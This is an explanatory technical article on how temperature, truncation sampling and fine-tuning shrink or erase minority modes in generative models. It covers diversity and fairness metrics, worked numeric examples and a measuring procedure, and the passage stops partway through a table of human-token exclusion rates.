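# How sampling and fine-tuning choices erase minority modes of a learned distribution

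## What a minority mode is and how it can be lost

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns a probability distribution from training examples and produces new text, images or other data resembling them. The examples come from an unknown distribution p_data, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring its own distribution p_θ close to p_data (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*).

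A separate routine, the sampler, then draws outputs from the learned distribution, and its usual settings favour probable outputs. Most models in public use have also gone through fine-tuning, further training that changes the probabilities themselves. Both steps usually improve the typical output, but they also make some outputs rarer or impossible. Those may include an unusual proof, a minority opinion, or the faces of a group with few photographs in the training data.

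### Three types of model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one, and the model repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The sampler's settings act on single tokens, but readers care about properties of the whole text, such as which side an essay takes. One early token can determine the side, since an essay that opens with "Yes" will usually argue for yes. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to produce the base model. All later training, from imitating example answers to tuning on human preferences, is called post-training.

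A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from training photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. A GAN's distribution is implicit in how often random latent vectors produce each type of image, and the GAN does not compute the probability of any given image. A type of image that no latent vector produces has probability zero.

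A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually corrupts training data into noise, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. In text-to-image systems, the prompt influences every step, and a setting called guidance strengthens that influence.

### Modes, entropy and divergence

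A mode here is a distinct kind of output that has a noticeable share of a distribution's probability, such as one answer to a question, one viewpoint or one group of faces. A minority mode is a valid mode with a small share.

Suppose a question has three valid answers, A, B and C, which 70%, 25% and 5% of people would give, and a model has learned those shares exactly. C is the minority mode. The human shares are the target distribution, the standard for judging any loss. Judging the same model against a different target, such as an ideal in which all three answers appear equally often, would lead to a different conclusion.

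Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The distribution over the three answers has an entropy of 0.75 nats. Raising e to that power gives 2.1, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. So the distribution is about as varied as a choice between two equally likely answers, although it contains three.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

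D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree, and it is not symmetric. Suppose q drops C and divides its share between A and B in proportion to their probabilities under p. Then D(p‖q) is infinite, because p gives C a probability of 5% and q gives it zero, while D(q‖p) is only 0.05.

Language models train on the direction of the divergence that penalises omissions, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, call "mode-covering". Whenever a word appears in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log of the probability it gave that word, which grows without limit as the probability nears zero. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) notes that the reverse direction penalises implausible outputs heavily but omissions only mildly, so it tends to produce models with missing modes. *NIPS 2016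 Tutorial* (2017) reports that GANs that minimise approximations of the mode-covering direction also lose modes, so the choice of divergence cannot be the whole cause of the problem in GANs.

### Rare answers and rare errors

Mode-covering training heavily penalizes a model for giving zero probability to a word that actually occurs, so the model learns to give a little probability to every word, including words that make no sense in context. Hewitt and colleagues model the result as a mixture of the true distribution, with weight λ, and something close to uniform noise, with weight 1 − λ.

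Each nonsensical token has a tiny probability, but there are many of them. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens for the gibberish that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced when they sampled from it directly. Once a nonsensical token enters the text, the model is continuing a passage unlike anything in its training data, so its next predictions get worse.

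Engineers adopted low temperature and truncation to get rid of this tail. People working on image generation have the same motive. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the 2022 paper behind the guidance setting, describes the intended effect of such sampling as less diversity in exchange for higher quality per sample. Nobody intended to remove C, but probability alone does not distinguish it from a mistake.

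Suppose the model puts 8% of its probability on mistakes, and 6 of those 8 points on one popular misconception. The valid answers shrink to 64.4%, 23% and 4.6%. The misconception now outranks C, so any cut-off that removes it also removes C. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) show that if a model's underestimates stay within a known bound, a high enough threshold is guaranteed to remove every token that the true distribution excludes. They also show that thresholds inevitably discard some valid tokens, and that no threshold can remove a bad token and keep a good one that has less probability.

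A fall in variety is not by itself evidence of harm, since some of the variety was error. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the loss of errors from the loss of varied correct answers by comparing the base version of Olmo 3, an open language model, with its post-trained versions on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, a test of obeying formatting instructions, and 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

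### Sharpening, truncation and retraining

There are three ways to lose C from a model that has learned it.

Sharpening raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 does this with the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the shares to get 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, which rescale to 88.3%, 11.3% and 0.45%. C falls from one answer in 20 to one in 222, but no finite power can reduce it to zero.

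Truncation sets the probability of some options to exactly zero. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the most probable answers until they cover 90% of the probability, so it keeps A and B and discards C.

Retraining changes the model's own probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning moves them to 85%, 14.9% and 0.1%.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | KL divergence from the original |
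|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.11 | 0 |
| Sharpened (T = 0.5) | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| Truncated (top-p = 0.9) | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% | 1.78 | infinite |
| Retrained (invented figures) | 85% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 1.54 | 0.19 |

By entropy the truncated distribution looks the healthiest of the altered ones, although it is the only one in which C can never appear.

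Sharpening and truncation happen at sampling time and don't change the model, so anyone who controls the sampler can undo them by changing a setting. Users of commercial products often can't change those settings, so for them the loss may still be complete.

Retraining builds the loss of C into the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so even plain sampling, at T = 1 and without truncation, now returns C once in a thousand answers. A higher temperature could reverse this only if fine-tuning had done nothing except sharpen the distribution. In the invented case above, a temperature of about 2.7 lifts C back to 5%, but leaves B at 33% and A at 62%. A worse side effect appears if the model also spreads 1% of its probability evenly over a thousand nonsensical outputs, because the same temperature raises their combined probability to about 90%.

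Real models behave similarly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests several language models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and concludes that temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's existing ranking but cannot move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. At a temperature of 5, one model, Qwen3-4B, produced almost no valid output.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes a test on two models that had gone through preference tuning and then further training on answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Their simulated respondents varied too little, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the spread of answers. Since T = 1 samples from the model's unaltered distribution, the sampler did not cause the low variety. Higher temperatures might still have recovered some of it, but the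 test did not go above 1.

### Modes the model never learned

The examples so far assume that the model learned C. Sometimes it never did, and then neither the sampler nor fine-tuning is responsible for the loss. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares the images generated by a GAN for churches with its training photographs. People, cars and fences cover fewer pixels in the generated images because the generator leaves them out, not because it draws them badly. Someone looking at a single generated image would not notice the omission, since many real photographs of churches have no people in them.

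Language models also seem to produce less diverse text than their training data contains, though the gap is smaller. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested three families of models whose training text is public. They gave each model opening fragments of three to five tokens and compared its short continuations with those in the training text. They measured diversity as an effective number of distinguishable continuations, which is related to the 2.1 above but accounts for variety in the openings. For OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, this number was 339 in the training text and 297 under plain sampling, a shortfall of 12%. The shortfall was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Always taking the most probable token increased OLMo's shortfall to 35%.

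On these figures, most of OLMo's loss under that last rule comes from the sampler, but about a third of it was there before any sampling setting was applied. The measure covers overall variety in snippets of two to four tokens, so it can't show whether a particular viewpoint or answer is missing. A model could fall 12% short by being slightly too confident everywhere.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

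In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few modes. Model collapse happens across successive models, which degrade as they train on data generated by earlier ones.

The older term, mode collapse, comes from work on GANs. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* uses it for a generator that maps many latent vectors to the same output, and notes that partial collapse is common and complete collapse is rare. The term is now also used for post-trained chatbots and image generators. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that developers of these systems tolerate it because the default output gets visibly better, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs. The newer term, model collapse, is less settled. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of it across 28 papers, including one that other researchers call mode collapse.

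Sampling and fine-tuning choices combine when someone trains a new model on sharpened outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that an outcome with a probability below 1/M will on average appear less than once in M samples, so a model that learns from those samples tends to lose it. In 100 answers drawn from the original 70/25/5 distribution, the chance that C is absent is 0.6%, but it rises to 64% if the answers are drawn at T = 0.5. Nothing in a sample without C would lead a new model to give C more probability than nonsense, and resetting the temperature to 1 will not restore it.

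*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a model that repeatedly adds its own outputs to its training data and retrains. If the temperature is below 1 and training is sufficiently accurate, the probability of most outputs eventually approaches zero, unless enough outside data is added in each round.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts of model collapse assume developers throw away their old data at every round, which they consider unrealistic. They still take the threat to rare data seriously. But keeping the old data is a weaker safeguard once the new data are biased. In the process that Marchi and colleagues analysed, the original examples stay in the training set, but generated ones increasingly outnumber them. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for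 filtering in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. In their mathematical model, variety survives if developers keep all the old data and add unfiltered outputs, but shrinks towards zero if they add only the outputs closest to a narrow reference set.

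## How to measure whether a minority mode has survived

The same set of samples can overrepresent or underrepresent a minority mode, depending on the target distribution. Suppose an image generator receives the prompt "a software developer" 1,000 times, and 200 of the pictures show women. If women make up 15% of the developers in its training photographs, the pictures overrepresent them relative to the training data. If women hold 25% of real software developer jobs, the pictures underrepresent them relative to the workforce. If the target is an equal split, the generator shows less than half as many women as it should.

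### Choosing a target

Training data is the best target for finding out what a sampler or a round of fine-tuning did, because comparing outputs with it separates bias the model inherited from bias a later step added. The comparison is easy to get wrong when training captions and prompts differ. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the gender ratios in pictures from Stable Diffusion with those in its training set. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the links between gender and occupation considerably. But the training captions often mentioned gender and the prompts did not, and most of the exaggeration disappeared once the researchers allowed for such differences.

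A real population is the natural target when outputs stand in for people, as simulated survey respondents do, or when a picture suggests who does a job. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) uses the US workforce as its target. In occupations where most workers are men, the models almost always enlarged the male majority. In occupations where most are women, the Flux models more often enlarged the majority and the Stable Diffusion models more often shrank it. The drawback of this target is that a model with a perfect score also reproduces the workforce's inequalities.

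Equal representation avoids that problem. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) adopts it and notes that a skewed generator could do harm when used to draw suspects' faces or to produce extra medical images for training diagnostic systems. Equal representation suits opinions less well, because it would give a fringe answer the same weight as a majority one. The shares also depend on how the answers are listed. For example, splitting one of three answers into two would raise its combined share from 33% to 50%.

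The examples below keep the target from the previous section, a question that 70% of people answer with A, 25% with B and 5% with C.

### How an average hides an erased mode

The collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The collision probability is the sum of the squared shares, and its inverse is an effective number of modes. If modes A, B and C have shares of 70/25/5, the sum is 0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 = 0.555, which gives 1.80 effective modes. A model that answers 55/45/0 has a collision probability of 0.505, which gives 1.98 effective modes. Its score is higher even though it has lost C, because the more even split between A and B outweighs the loss.

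Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get the collision ratio:

R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio of 1 means calibrated diversity, and a ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform. Sharpening the example at T = 0.5 gives R = 1.43, which clearly indicates too little diversity. The 55/45/0 model has a ratio of 0.91, which makes it slightly too varied by this measure. A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that each mode has the right probability, since a model that gives A 5% and C 70% would also score 1.

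When the target is a group of m survey respondents, of whom mₐ chose answer a, Skobelev and colleagues estimate its collision probability as

Ĉ = Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [m(m − 1)]

This counts only pairs of different people, because pairing respondents with themselves would add guaranteed matches and make the population look more uniform than it is. Before any fine-tuning on survey answers, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Computer programs almost never match exactly, so for them a similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs, replaced the exact match.

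The model's and the target's collision probabilities can differ by at most √D(target‖model), the square root of the KL divergence, so a model close to its target by this measure must have nearly the right diversity. But a model with nearly the right diversity can still be far from its target. The 55/45/0 model's collision probability is off by only 0.05, yet its divergence is infinite.

Ecologists have a family of effective numbers, the Hill numbers, with a setting q that controls how much rare species count:

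N_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

| Order q | 70/25/5 | 55/45/0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number of modes) | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 1.99 |
| 1 (exponential of entropy, as a limit) | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| 2 (inverse collision probability) | 1.80 | 1.98 |

The low orders correctly show a loss where order 2 shows a gain, but they don't show what was lost. If a popular misconception replaced C at the same 5%, every number in the middle column would stay the same.

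### Scoring free text

These formulas assume that someone has already sorted the outputs into modes. With free text, researchers often skip the sorting and measure how much the outputs differ. The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, can score one opinion in two wordings higher than two opposite opinions. "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes ought to go up" contain seven different words out of eight, so they score 0.88. "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall" contain four out of six, so they score 0.67.

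Long outputs also score lower because words recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), a version that adjusts for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N), the number expected from N random draws out of V possible n-grams. Another common measure, self-BLEU, averages the n-gram overlap between each output and the others, so a lower value means more variety.

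None of these measures considers meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set described different situations, and the other repeated one situation in different word orders. Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more varied, gave the first set 0.486 and the repetitive set 0.593. Sentences with randomly shuffled words also scored high. This error can hide a real loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues measured stories from Olmo 3, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while a measure of semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

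That second measure was mean embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and the score averages one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs:

mean distance = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

If outputs within a mode were identical and different modes had nothing in common, this average over many outputs would equal 1 − C(p). Erasing C would then raise it from 0.445 to 0.495, the same mistake as before. The average also levels off as the number of modes grows, with ten equally common modes giving 0.90 and twenty giving 0.95.

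The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, keeps growing in proportion to the number of modes. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n outputs and uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When outputs within each mode are identical and outputs from different modes have zero similarity, the Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy, so it falls from 2.11 to 1.99 when C disappears. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill orders. At order 0.5, it ranked the two sets of dog sentences correctly, with scores of 2.69 and 1.92.

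The result depends heavily on the similarity function. Two equally common opinions count as 2 modes if their similarity is 0, 1.75 if it is 0.5, and 1.22 if it is 0.9. An embedding that mostly reflects topic may well place "Taxes should rise" close to "Taxes should fall". Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that judges whether one output contradicts another. This comes closer to detecting disagreement, but they could not tell whether the contradictions came from truly different stances or from incoherence.

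The choice of embedding can determine whether model text looks much less diverse than human text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding that captures meaning, the Vendi scores were similar, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With one that captures style, they were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They separately varied the number of categories, the evenness of their shares and the distance between them. Every measure responded to more than one of these, so a change in score is not enough to tell which of them changed. They advise against mean embedding distance, the most popular choice, and found that graph entropy performed best overall. The rankings depended somewhat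 on the embedding model.

### Precision and recall for images

Image researchers usually compare generated pictures with real ones. If P is the distribution of real images and Q the model's, the ideal definitions, as Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023) state them in *TopP&R*, are

precision = Q(support of P)
recall = P(support of Q)

where the support is everything that a distribution can produce. Precision is the share of generated images that could be real. Recall is the share of real images that the model could generate. Truncation that removes C lowers ideal recall to 0.95. Sharpening leaves it at 1 however rare C becomes, since C is still possible.

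Nobody can observe the support directly, so Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues approximate it in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They convert 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into vectors and draw a sphere around each generated image, with a radius equal to the distance to its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. It can reveal losses that the Fréchet inception distance, the most widely used single score for image generators, misses. For lemons and broccoli, the GAN they tested had a good Fréchet score but very low recall.

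Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found a weakness in this approximation. A bizarre generated image has no close neighbours, so the sphere around it is huge and may include real images that the model cannot produce. Their alternative, coverage, draws the spheres around the real images and measures the fraction that contain a generated image. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and each sphere reaching its centre's fifth-nearest neighbour, a perfect model should score about 0.97.

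Coverage and recall also differ in the losses they detect. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) took ten clusters of artificial data and removed nine, either one at a time, which resembles truncation, or by shrinking all nine together, which resembles sharpening. Coverage passed both checks, while improved recall, the version described above, passed only the first. None of the six diversity measures they tested passed another check, in which one broad cluster replaced two separate ones. They conclude that such scores can at best rank models and can't show that any of them is good.

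Recall and coverage are also averages over the real images. Losing every member of a 5% group lowers either score by about five points, but a small loss spread across all groups can do the same. Computing recall separately for each group distinguishes the two cases, much as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did for separate object categories.

### Counting a group directly

The most direct measure compares the group's share of the outputs, n_g / n, with its share of the target distribution. It shows whether the group has survived, which the general scores do not, but somebody has to specify the group in advance and label every output.

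Labelling errors matter most for small groups. Suppose a classifier recognises members of the group with probability α and correctly rejects everyone else with probability γ. If the true share is s, the measured share will on average be

ŝ = sα + (1 − s)(1 − γ)

If a classifier correctly labels 97% of minority samples and 97% of all others, it will label 7.7% of samples as minority when the true share is 5%, and 3% when the minority mode has vanished.

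Teo and colleagues checked this error model against thousands of generated faces that workers had labelled by hand. For one GAN, the share estimated with a gender classifier of about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of its true value, and correcting for the classifier's known error rates cut this error to 0.62%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the uncorrected error.

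Solving the equation for s gives the basic correction:

s = (ŝ − (1 − γ)) / (α + γ − 1)

Correcting for the classifier's error rates turns the measured 7.7% back into 5%. But if the classifier wrongly counts 4% of non-members as members, instead of 3%, the same 7.7% corresponds to a true share of only 4.0%. The error rates therefore have to be measured on generated images or very similar ones. Hand labels also have limits, because annotators judge a generated face by its appearance, and Teo and colleagues offered them only two gender categories.

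### How many samples it takes

A mode with share s fails to appear in n independent samples with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

| True share | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 16 | Missed by 20 | Missed by 100 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 85% | 82% | 37% | 299 |

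These sample sizes are only enough to show that the mode exists. A test needs about 500 samples to have an 80% chance of detecting that a mode has shrunk from 5% to 2.5%, at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate.

Many studies draw far fewer outputs per prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used 10, and Karouzos and colleagues used 16. For a single prompt, a sample of that size can show that the leading answer has become more dominant, but it gives almost no evidence of whether a 5% answer has survived.

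Pooling results across prompts helps if the same mode recurs, as women do across pictures of different occupations. With 1,000 prompts and 16 outputs each, a perfectly calibrated model would produce no examples of a 5% mode on about 440 prompts. A model that produces none on any of the 1,000 has clearly lost the mode or nearly lost it. Pooling doesn't help with a viewpoint that is specific to one question. If the question is multiple-choice, researchers can avoid sampling by reading the model's probability for each answer option directly, as Skobelev and colleagues do.

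### Automatic scores and human judgement

Human ratings can check an automatic diversity score, but people tend to confuse variety with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three evaluators rated sets of five stories from each of three training methods. The method with the lowest quality rating, 1.8 out of 5, got 2.95 for diversity, which placed it lower relative to the other methods than the automatic measure did. The suggested explanation is that readers hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are poor.

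Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a cheaper judge of diversity, and it agreed with trained human annotators on 80.6% of comparisons. When they asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second one 87% of the time, so they had it score each set separately.

Even flawless ratings of this type would not help much with minority modes. A set of five outputs from a perfectly calibrated model lacks a 5% mode 77% of the time, so a reader has no reason to find its absence unusual. Human raters are more useful for deciding which mode each output belongs to.

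### Separating removed errors from lost answers

A raw share can mislead when the error rate changes. Suppose 40% of a base model's outputs are wrong and 3% are C, so that C makes up 5% of the valid answers. Fine-tuning then removes every error and leaves C at 3%. The raw share has not moved, but C has lost two fifths of its place among valid answers. The remedy is to divide by the valid outputs only:

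share of C among valid outputs = P(C) / P(valid)

Karouzos and colleagues did the equivalent for mean embedding distance. They computed it over all 16 outputs and again over only the correct ones, then divided the fall in the second by the fall in the first. This gave the 83% and 38% in the previous section. The method needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, and its result is still an average. As they acknowledge, their scores show that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives it has lost. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is even less informative here because any correct answer counts.

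Opinion questions and story prompts have no answer key, so a person or a model must judge which answers are valid. A judge who mistakes unusual answers for wrong ones will count the loss of valid minority answers as a reduction in errors.

### A measuring procedure

1. Before sampling, write down the target, the list of modes with their target shares, and the rule for calling an output valid. If the minority mode is a viewpoint, have people who hold it check the rule.

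2. Set the number of samples from the smallest share that matters, and draw them independently from a fixed prompt. Repeat with several wordings. Teo and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt with the same meaning could markedly alter the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures.

3. For a language model, sample both the base and the fine-tuned version, each at T = 1 without truncation and again with the settings that users get. Plain sampling isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and the difference between settings isolates the sampler. Matching the settings across models is not enough. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.95. If a single token decided the 70/25/5 example, those settings would cut C to 1% and then discard it, even from a perfect model.

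4. Label the outputs without knowing which model produced them. Check a random subset by hand, including outputs that the classifier rejected, and correct the shares for its errors.

5. Report each mode's share of the valid outputs beside its target share, with a margin of error, and give the error rate separately. A Vendi score or collision ratio can go alongside as a summary of overall spread.

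6. If a mode never appears, report how common it could still be. With perfect labels, no sightings in 299 samples put its share below 1% with 95% confidence, whereas none in 16 only put it below 17%. Then ask the model for the missing mode explicitly. If it can produce a good example, the mode has dropped out of the default outputs but the model has not lost the ability to express it.

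## Temperature and truncation in text generation

At each step, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities. If lᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T)

In terms of the model's own probabilities p, this is the power rule introduced earlier:

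qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a single token decides the answer in the 70/25/5 example.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59.7% | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 79.8% | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0002% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model gives A 14 times the probability of C. The sampler raises that ratio to the power 1/T, which makes it 43 to 1 at T = 0.7 and 196 to 1 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the sampler always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. It would return A every time even if the split were 51 to 49. Tests at very low temperatures can therefore miss failures that users see at higher ones.

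### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Temperature acts on one token at a time, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose answer A has a single wording with probability 40%, and answer B has six wordings with probability 10% each, all starting with the same token. B's first token has probability 60%, so greedy decoding picks it and produces answer B, although A's wording is four times as probable as any wording of B. Beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one, would return A even if it kept only two partial texts.

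At T = 0.5 the two kinds of sharpening move the answers in opposite directions. Squaring the probabilities of the seven complete texts and rescaling gives A 73% and B 27%. Squaring them token by token gives A 31% and B 69%. The difference comes from the rescaling at each step:

q(x) = Π p(xₜ | earlier tokens)^(1/T) / Zₜ

where Zₜ is the sum of the sharpened probabilities of all tokens at step t. After B's first token, six continuations have a probability of 1/6 each, so Z is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. Dividing by it multiplies the probability of every wording of B by six. A has only one continuation, so its Z is 1 and it gets no such boost.

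The effect on a minority mode also depends on how many tokens it takes to reach it. If a single token with a probability of 5% leads to the mode and the only alternative has 95%, T = 0.5 cuts the mode's share to 0.28%. If reaching the mode instead takes three two-way choices, each going toward it with a probability of about 37%, its share is again 5% but falls only to 1.6% at T = 0.5. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove the mode in the first case and leave its share unchanged in the second.

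### The truncation rules

Truncation rules differ in how they choose the allowed set, the tokens the sampler can still pick at a given step. In the table, H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and the last column shows the result of applying each rule to the 70/25/5 example at T = 1.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | What happens to C |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | Deleted at k = 2, kept at k = 3 or more |
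| Top-p, or nucleus | The most probable, until their total reaches p | Deleted at p = 0.9 |
| Min-p | Those with at least a fraction m of the top token's probability | Deleted at m = 0.1, kept at m = 0.05 |
| Epsilon | Those with a probability above ε | Kept at ε = 0.0009 |
| Eta | Those with a probability above the smaller of ε and √ε · exp(−H) | Kept at ε = 0.0009 |
| Locally typical | Those whose −ln p is closest to H, until their total reaches τ | Deleted at τ = 0.9 |

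Top-p would remove C even at p = 0.95, because A and B together have a probability of exactly 0.95. Min-p would remove C at m = 0.1, where the threshold is 7%, but keep it at m = 0.05, where the threshold is 3.5%.

Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their surprisal, −ln p, is to the entropy of the distribution, which is the average surprisal. The entropy here is 0.75, and the surprisals are 0.36 for A, 1.39 for B and 3.00 for C, so C ranks last. With other distributions, this rule can remove even the most probable token.

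Epsilon and eta sampling differ when many tokens are plausible. If 10,000 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0001, and an epsilon threshold of 0.0009 rejects them all. The eta threshold drops to 0.000003 and keeps them all.

Samplers often combine truncation with temperature, and the combination can delete a mode that either setting alone would keep. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), who introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*, apply temperature before computing the threshold. At T = 0.7, A has a probability of 79.8% and C has 1.8%. With m = 0.05, the threshold is 4.0%, so min-p removes C.

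Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. At T = 1.5, A and B cover 89.7% of the probability, so top-p at 0.9 now keeps C. But if the model had also spread 1% of its original probability over a thousand nonsensical tokens, top-p at this temperature would keep about six in ten of them.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Min-k Sampling* that temperature should affect the choice among plausible tokens but not which tokens count as plausible. Their rule sorts the logits and cuts at the position i where the drop to the next logit, divided by i, is largest. Temperature scales every drop by the same factor, so it doesn't move the cut. On mathematics problems at T = 10, accuracy was near zero with top-k, top-p and min-p, while min-k still produced usable reasoning.

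Min-k can still delete a minority mode despite this stability. If the next token after C has a probability of 0.1%, min-k cuts after C and keeps all three answers. But if that token has a probability of 1% and the rest decline gradually, the largest weighted drop comes after A, so min-k deletes B and C at every temperature.

### The case for truncation

Even a small chance of error at each token makes an error likely somewhere in a long text. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on nonsensical tokens, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one. Hewitt and colleagues use a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four to show how one such token spoils the rest of the text. When they mixed uniform noise into the model's predictions, it produced gibberish from the first word drawn from the noise onwards.

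Their remedy, which they call desmoothing, removes the noise that training has mixed into the true distribution. If the noise has a weight of at most 20% and is spread almost evenly over 50,000 tokens, no purely noisy token can have a probability much above 0.0004%. Any token well above that must belong to the true distribution, so a sampler should keep it. By this reasoning C, at 5%, is not noise, and top-p should not delete it. Hewitt and colleagues make the same criticism with a real example, in which GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after the word "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 deletes every other continuation.

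Hewitt et al. designed eta sampling to avoid cutting plausible words, and human readers found its long documents more plausible than those of earlier methods. Its threshold depends on entropy because they assume that models put less noise into distributions with many plausible continuations, which they concede is probably their weakest assumption. Desmoothing gives no reason to remove a popular misconception, which is common in the training text, so eta sampling would keep it.

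### How often truncation removes a human choice

The most direct measurement of what truncation costs comes from Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They took 5,261 texts by people, consisting of 1,947 samples of fiction from BookCorpus, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports from WikiNews. Five open models, GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B, then computed the probability of every possible next token at each position. If the writer's actual token fell outside the allowed set, the sampler could not have produced it there. The exclusion rate is the fraction of tokens for which this happened:

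exclusion rate = excluded human tokens / all human tokens

| Setting | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
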